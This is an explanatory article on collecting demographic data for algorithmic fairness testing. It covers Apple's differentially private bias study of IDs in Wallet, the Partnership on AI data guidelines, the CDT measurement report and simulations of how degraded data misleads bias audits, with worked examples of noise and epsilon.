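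The paper cited two executive orders that President Biden signed in 2021 as examples of new data collection in the United States: Order 13985, on racial equity across the federal government, and Order 14035, on diversity in the federal workforce. President Trump revoked both on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148*. The two orders were directed at federal agencies, so their revocation does not in itself prevent a private company from testing its systems for discrimination.

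## The privacy study with Apple and the guidelines for data collection

The 2022 paper described what could go wrong when organisations collect demographic data, but included few instructions. Villeneuve's next two publications on the subject are more practical. One examines a privacy method that Apple used to check a new feature for bias, and the other is a set of guidelines for collecting demographic data to use in fairness tests.

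### What Apple disclosed

In 2022 Apple released IDs in Wallet, which lets people in some US states keep a digital copy of their driving licence or state identity card on their phone. Users go through several checks to show that the card is theirs, and the state then approves or rejects their request. If the checks went wrong more often for older people, for example, fewer of them could use the feature.

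*Eyes Off My Data* (December 2023), by Villeneuve, Park and McCullough, describes how Apple looked for such differences. At the end of setup, a screen asks users whether they will share details such as their age range and sex. Users can refuse, or agree and change their minds later, and Apple uses the data for only 90 days after they agree. Apple says neither it nor the state learns any individual's answers. Apple also tested the feature with users and discussed inclusivity with the states and its suppliers.

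The paper does not report how many users agreed, how much noise Apple added to their data, or whether the results differed between groups. The study may also have missed people who gave up halfway through the setup, because the question comes at the end, and a test for bias needs to include them.

### From a query to a noisy total

Apple combined two techniques. Federated statistics means computing on each person's own device and sending only results to be combined, so that raw data are not collected centrally. Differential privacy means adding random noise so that a published result reveals almost nothing about whether any one person's data were used. Together they work roughly like this:

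1. An analyst writes a query, such as whether the user is over 65 and her setup failed, and gets it approved.
2. The company sends the query to the phones of people who have agreed to take part.
3. Each phone works out the answer from the data stored on it.
4. The phone adds noise, for instance by sometimes reporting the opposite of the true answer.
5. A server combines the reports. A cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation can keep it from reading any single report.
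6. The analyst corrects the total for the average effect of the noise.

This is the local version of differential privacy. In the central version, the server receives the true answers and adds noise to the total, so people have to trust whoever runs the server.

The following numbers are an illustration and not Apple's settings. Suppose each phone reports truthfully whether its owner belongs to a group with probability 3/4, and falsely with probability 1/4. If 10% of the owners belong to the group, the expected share of phones that report "yes" is:

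0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.30

The analyst knows that 25% would report "yes" even if nobody belonged to the group, and that the share would rise to 75% if everybody did. She can therefore work backwards:

(0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.10

She recovers the 10% without learning much about anyone. Of the people whose phones report "yes", only a quarter are members.

A number called epsilon (ε), or the privacy budget, measures the strength of the protection. In the local version, no report may be more than e^ε times as likely to come from one person as from another. Here a "yes" is three times as likely from a member as from a non-member, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Villeneuve and colleagues describe values up to 1 as highly private, values from 2 to 10 as giving some privacy, and values above 10 as giving little or none.

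The noise makes the estimate less accurate. With n people, its standard error is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / n) / 0.5

That is about 0.9 percentage points for 10,000 people but about 9 points for 100 people, which is nearly as large as the group itself.

Finding bias is harder still, because the analyst needs to know how often the system fails for the group. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users belong to it and setup fails for 20% of them. Members whose setup failed make up 2% of all users. The noisy estimate of this 2% also has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the group's estimated failure rate has a standard error of about 9 points. Without the noise, it would be 1.3 points. With it, a company could easily miss a failure rate twice as high as everyone else's.

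Central noise distorts the results much less because the server adds it only once. With the same ε and 100 people, it would typically change the count of members by about one, compared with about nine for local noise. Secure aggregation can narrow this difference because phones can add less noise if nobody sees their individual reports.

Each additional query also reduces the owner's privacy. If a phone answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, it would report "yes" about 75 times for a member and about 25 times for a non-member, which would reveal whether the owner is a member. The company therefore has to limit the number of queries as well as add noise to each answer.

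### What the experts advised

Partnership on AI (PAI) discussed Apple's method with 38 experts in two three-hour online workshops. The experts came from companies, universities and civil society, and specialised in privacy, algorithmic fairness, or racial, disability, gender and LGBTQIA+ equity. PAI staff led small-group discussions about how to collect data inclusively and how to balance privacy with accuracy for different groups. Villeneuve and colleagues also reviewed the literature and spoke to Apple staff every week.

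They concluded that the method improves privacy and security, but is not enough to deal with algorithmic bias or with all the risks of collecting demographic data. For example, a person's answer can stay secret on their phone even though the form had no correct category for them. They also suggest, plausibly but without having tested it, that someone who lives where gay sex is a crime may be more willing to state his sexuality truthfully if no central database stores it.

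Many of the guidelines apply to any fairness test. Organisations should give the team enough time, money and support from management, and pay outside experts and community groups for their help. They should research which categories matter, contact groups that are likely to be missing from the data, and let people check any traits a model has inferred.

They should also publish their definition of fairness. One common definition, the 80% rule, requires the worst-off group's success rate to be at least 80% of the best-off group's. If setup works for 90% of one group and 75% of another, the ratio is 83% and the system passes, even though setup fails two and a half times as often for the second group. Villeneuve and colleagues accept the rule as a starting point, but a company that relies on it should not claim its system is fair to everyone.

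For the method itself, they recommend using local noise with secure aggregation, choosing ε with the people most at risk of harm in mind, matching queries to the definition of fairness, and limiting how long the data remain available.

These recommendations can conflict. Local noise gives the most privacy but also hides small groups the most. According to the paper, such groups may need a higher ε to show up in the results, although they often have the most to fear from surveillance. A short retention period causes a similar problem. In the paper's example, 20 of 500 people belong to a small religious sect, and all 20 would have to share their data in the same period for the analysis to work. Even that would not be enough with the noise from the illustration above, because the standard error would be about 4 percentage points for a group that makes up 4% of the sample. The paper gives no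 general rule for choosing ε and leaves the choice to each team.

The paper is good evidence of which settings matter, because people from several fields examined a real case. It cannot show whether the method finds bias, since it contains no results and nobody tried the method on a system with a known bias. PAI states that assessing Apple's success was not its role. PAI funded the study itself, but Apple is a founding member of PAI and had an employee on its board at the time.

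Several experts praised Apple for the 90-day limit, the clear explanation to users and the oversight of queries, and the paper adds Apple's decision to ask for consent to that list. The experts already knew what Apple had done, so their agreement is weaker support for these measures than if they had recommended them independently.

### The guidelines

PAI released the first version of its guidelines on 14 May 2024 and a revised one on 23 January 2025. McCullough and Villeneuve, in *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, start from "data justice", by which they mean that people, both alone and as communities, should decide whether a dataset represents them, at what point, in what way and for what purpose. Four principles follow from it:

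- People should be able to describe their own identity where possible.
- Organisations should define fairness together with the people affected.
- Consent should be active, informed, accessible and ongoing.
- The analysis should concentrate on the groups most at risk of harm.

A working group of 16 people from companies, universities, civil society and government drafted the guidelines in monthly meetings from January 2023 to March 2024. Its members included staff of Apple and Google DeepMind. After the public comments, Partnership on AI put more emphasis on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, added collective rights to the definition of data justice, and counted age as demographic data, according to its *Creating Equitable AI Systems with the Participatory & Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*.

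The guidelines divide the work into seven stages, with documentation throughout. Each stage has a list of risks, questions for the team, minimum requirements and more ambitious recommendations. An implementation workbook and a case study accompany them. McCullough and Villeneuve use the example of a company that tests its software for screening CVs. If the company followed the guidelines, its decision about how to ask applicants for their gender might go like this:

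| Stage | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | Works out the options with experts and applicants, and settles on woman, man, non-binary and a write-in box |
| Consent | Asks applicants to opt in, explains that it will use the answers only to test the software, and tells them how they can withdraw |
| Collection | Tries out the form first, lets people choose more than one option, and checks that it works with screen readers |
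| Pre-processing | Keeps multiple answers instead of forcing each person into one category |
| Analysis | Compares how often the software shortlists each group, including combinations such as older women |
| Bias mitigation and results-sharing | Corrects the software or stops using it, and tells applicants what the test found |
| Removal, archive and destruction | Deletes every copy after the agreed use, unless applicants consented to an archive |

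The stages do not always run in order. If a company never asked about race, but the analysis suggests that its software treats Black women worse than white women, the company has to go back to the consent stage before collecting more data.

Small groups are hard to analyse even when the data is collected carefully. If only 12 applicants say they are non-binary, their shortlisting rate will be too uncertain to reveal much. For groups too small to analyse without endangering their privacy, McCullough and Villeneuve recommend interviews or focus groups. These can reveal a problem that would not show up in the statistics, but not how common it is.

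The minimum requirements fall well short of the principles. At the planning stage, a company can meet them by learning about affected communities from published research and intermediaries, without speaking to anyone in those communities. The recommendations go much further and would let people contest whether the system should exist, which a company has little reason to offer voluntarily.

The guidelines are also meant only for systems that stay the same after release, not those that keep learning. McCullough and Villeneuve hoped to cover these later, but PAI announced in January 2025 that the initiative had ended. PAI did not name any organisation that had used the guidelines. Apple and Google DeepMind staff helped write them, but that doesn't show that either company adopted them. There is no published test of whether the guidelines lead to better data or fairer systems.

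### Measuring bias without asking everyone

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit, published its own report on the problem, *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), in the same month as the first version of the guidelines. The report describes ten ways to look for unequal treatment, several of which need no new demographic data. For example, a company can send its hiring software made-up CVs with names common in different communities, compare results between postcodes, or look for clusters of people who get bad results.

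McCullough and Villeneuve focus on asking people directly and would allow guessed labels only as a last resort. Bogen also prefers to ask people directly, but points out that few tend to volunteer and that response rates differ between communities. She therefore doubts that opt-in consent is always enough to detect discrimination. Suppose setup fails for 20% of a group. If 40% of the people whose setup worked agree to share data, but only 20% of those whose setup failed do, the measured failure rate will be 11%. The guidelines recommend contacting under-represented groups and improving the consent process, which may help but takes time and money.

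Bogen's report is more useful to a company that has no data and needs a way to start, while the guidelines give more detail on how to treat the people who provide data. The two were presented together to PAI's partners on 30 May 2024, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *PAI Partner Roundtable* (2024). They are not independent, because Bogen took part in the Apple workshops and the working group for the guidelines, and McCullough commented on Bogen's report.

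"Eyes Off My Data" recommends no specific limit on how long to keep demographic data. Apple chose a limit of 90 days, but Bogen wrote that PAI had recommended keeping the data no longer than that. Within months, one company's limit had begun to look like a general standard. Airbnb and Meta used 30 days in their studies of race.

Her examples show that protecting privacy can, in practice, make small groups hard to see in the data. Meta had to merge Native Americans, Asian Americans, Pacific Islanders and multiracial people into one category to use differential privacy in its system for reducing racial differences in who sees adverts. The merged data could not show whether the system treated any one of these groups badly.

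### How much accuracy privacy costs

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, measured how much poor data can mislead someone who tests a system for bias. They used records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 people on low incomes in New York. They trained a model on part of each dataset to predict who would reoffend (Georgia) or who had public health insurance (New York). They then measured the gap between Black and white people on the remaining 30%, counting Native Americans with Black people in the New York data, and repeated this for 100 random splits of the data.

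Next they made the test data worse in five ways and checked how many of the new estimates still fell within the 95% confidence interval from the full data. They did this for the models as trained, which had fairly small racial gaps, and for versions in which they had created a large gap artificially. When the tester had individual records and the model's predictions, the results were as follows:

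| Change to the test data | Estimates still within the original interval |
|---|---|
| Keeping only 30% of the records | 68% on average |
| Removing six of the model's input variables | Under 1% with a large gap, 5% and 92% with a small one |
| Deleting 5% of the values of the top five variables, for the disadvantaged group only | At most 5% with a large gap, 50% and 73% with a small one |
| Replacing real records with synthetic ones | Under 1% with a large gap, at most 7% with a small one |

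Some estimates outside the interval led to the wrong conclusion, although such an estimate can still lead to the right one. With only 1,000 records and a real gap of 7 percentage points, the model appeared to disadvantage the wrong group in more than 10% of the samples. Synthetic data consistently made gaps look smaller than they were, and with one method of generating it, the model appeared to treat the groups equally every time.

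These results are a strong argument against testing for bias with synthetic data, one of the ten approaches Bogen lists. They could also help a European company show, as Article 4a of the AI Act requires, that it needs real data.

The results on data minimisation matter less for a company that tests its own system, because it already has the model's predictions. Missing input variables are a problem when an outside auditor has to run the model on incomplete records. The values deleted in the simulations were model inputs, so the simulations do not show what happens when people decline to state their race.

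The fifth change, differential privacy, gave much better results. Zaccour and colleagues added noise to the table of correct and incorrect predictions for each group. With all the test records and an ε of 0.5, every estimate stayed within the original interval. With 1,000 records and a large gap, only 8% of estimates stayed within it in the New York data and 41% in the Georgia data, partly because the samples were so small. Even then, the researchers thought a tester was highly unlikely to draw the wrong conclusion.

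This is encouraging for differential privacy in general, but less so for the local version that Villeneuve and colleagues recommend. The simulations added noise to finished totals, as the central version does. Local noise at the same ε would have caused much larger errors. The simulations also compared only two racial groups, each with thousands of members. A company that plans to use local noise could run a similar simulation before collecting data, to find out whether it would notice a gap in the smallest group it cares about.
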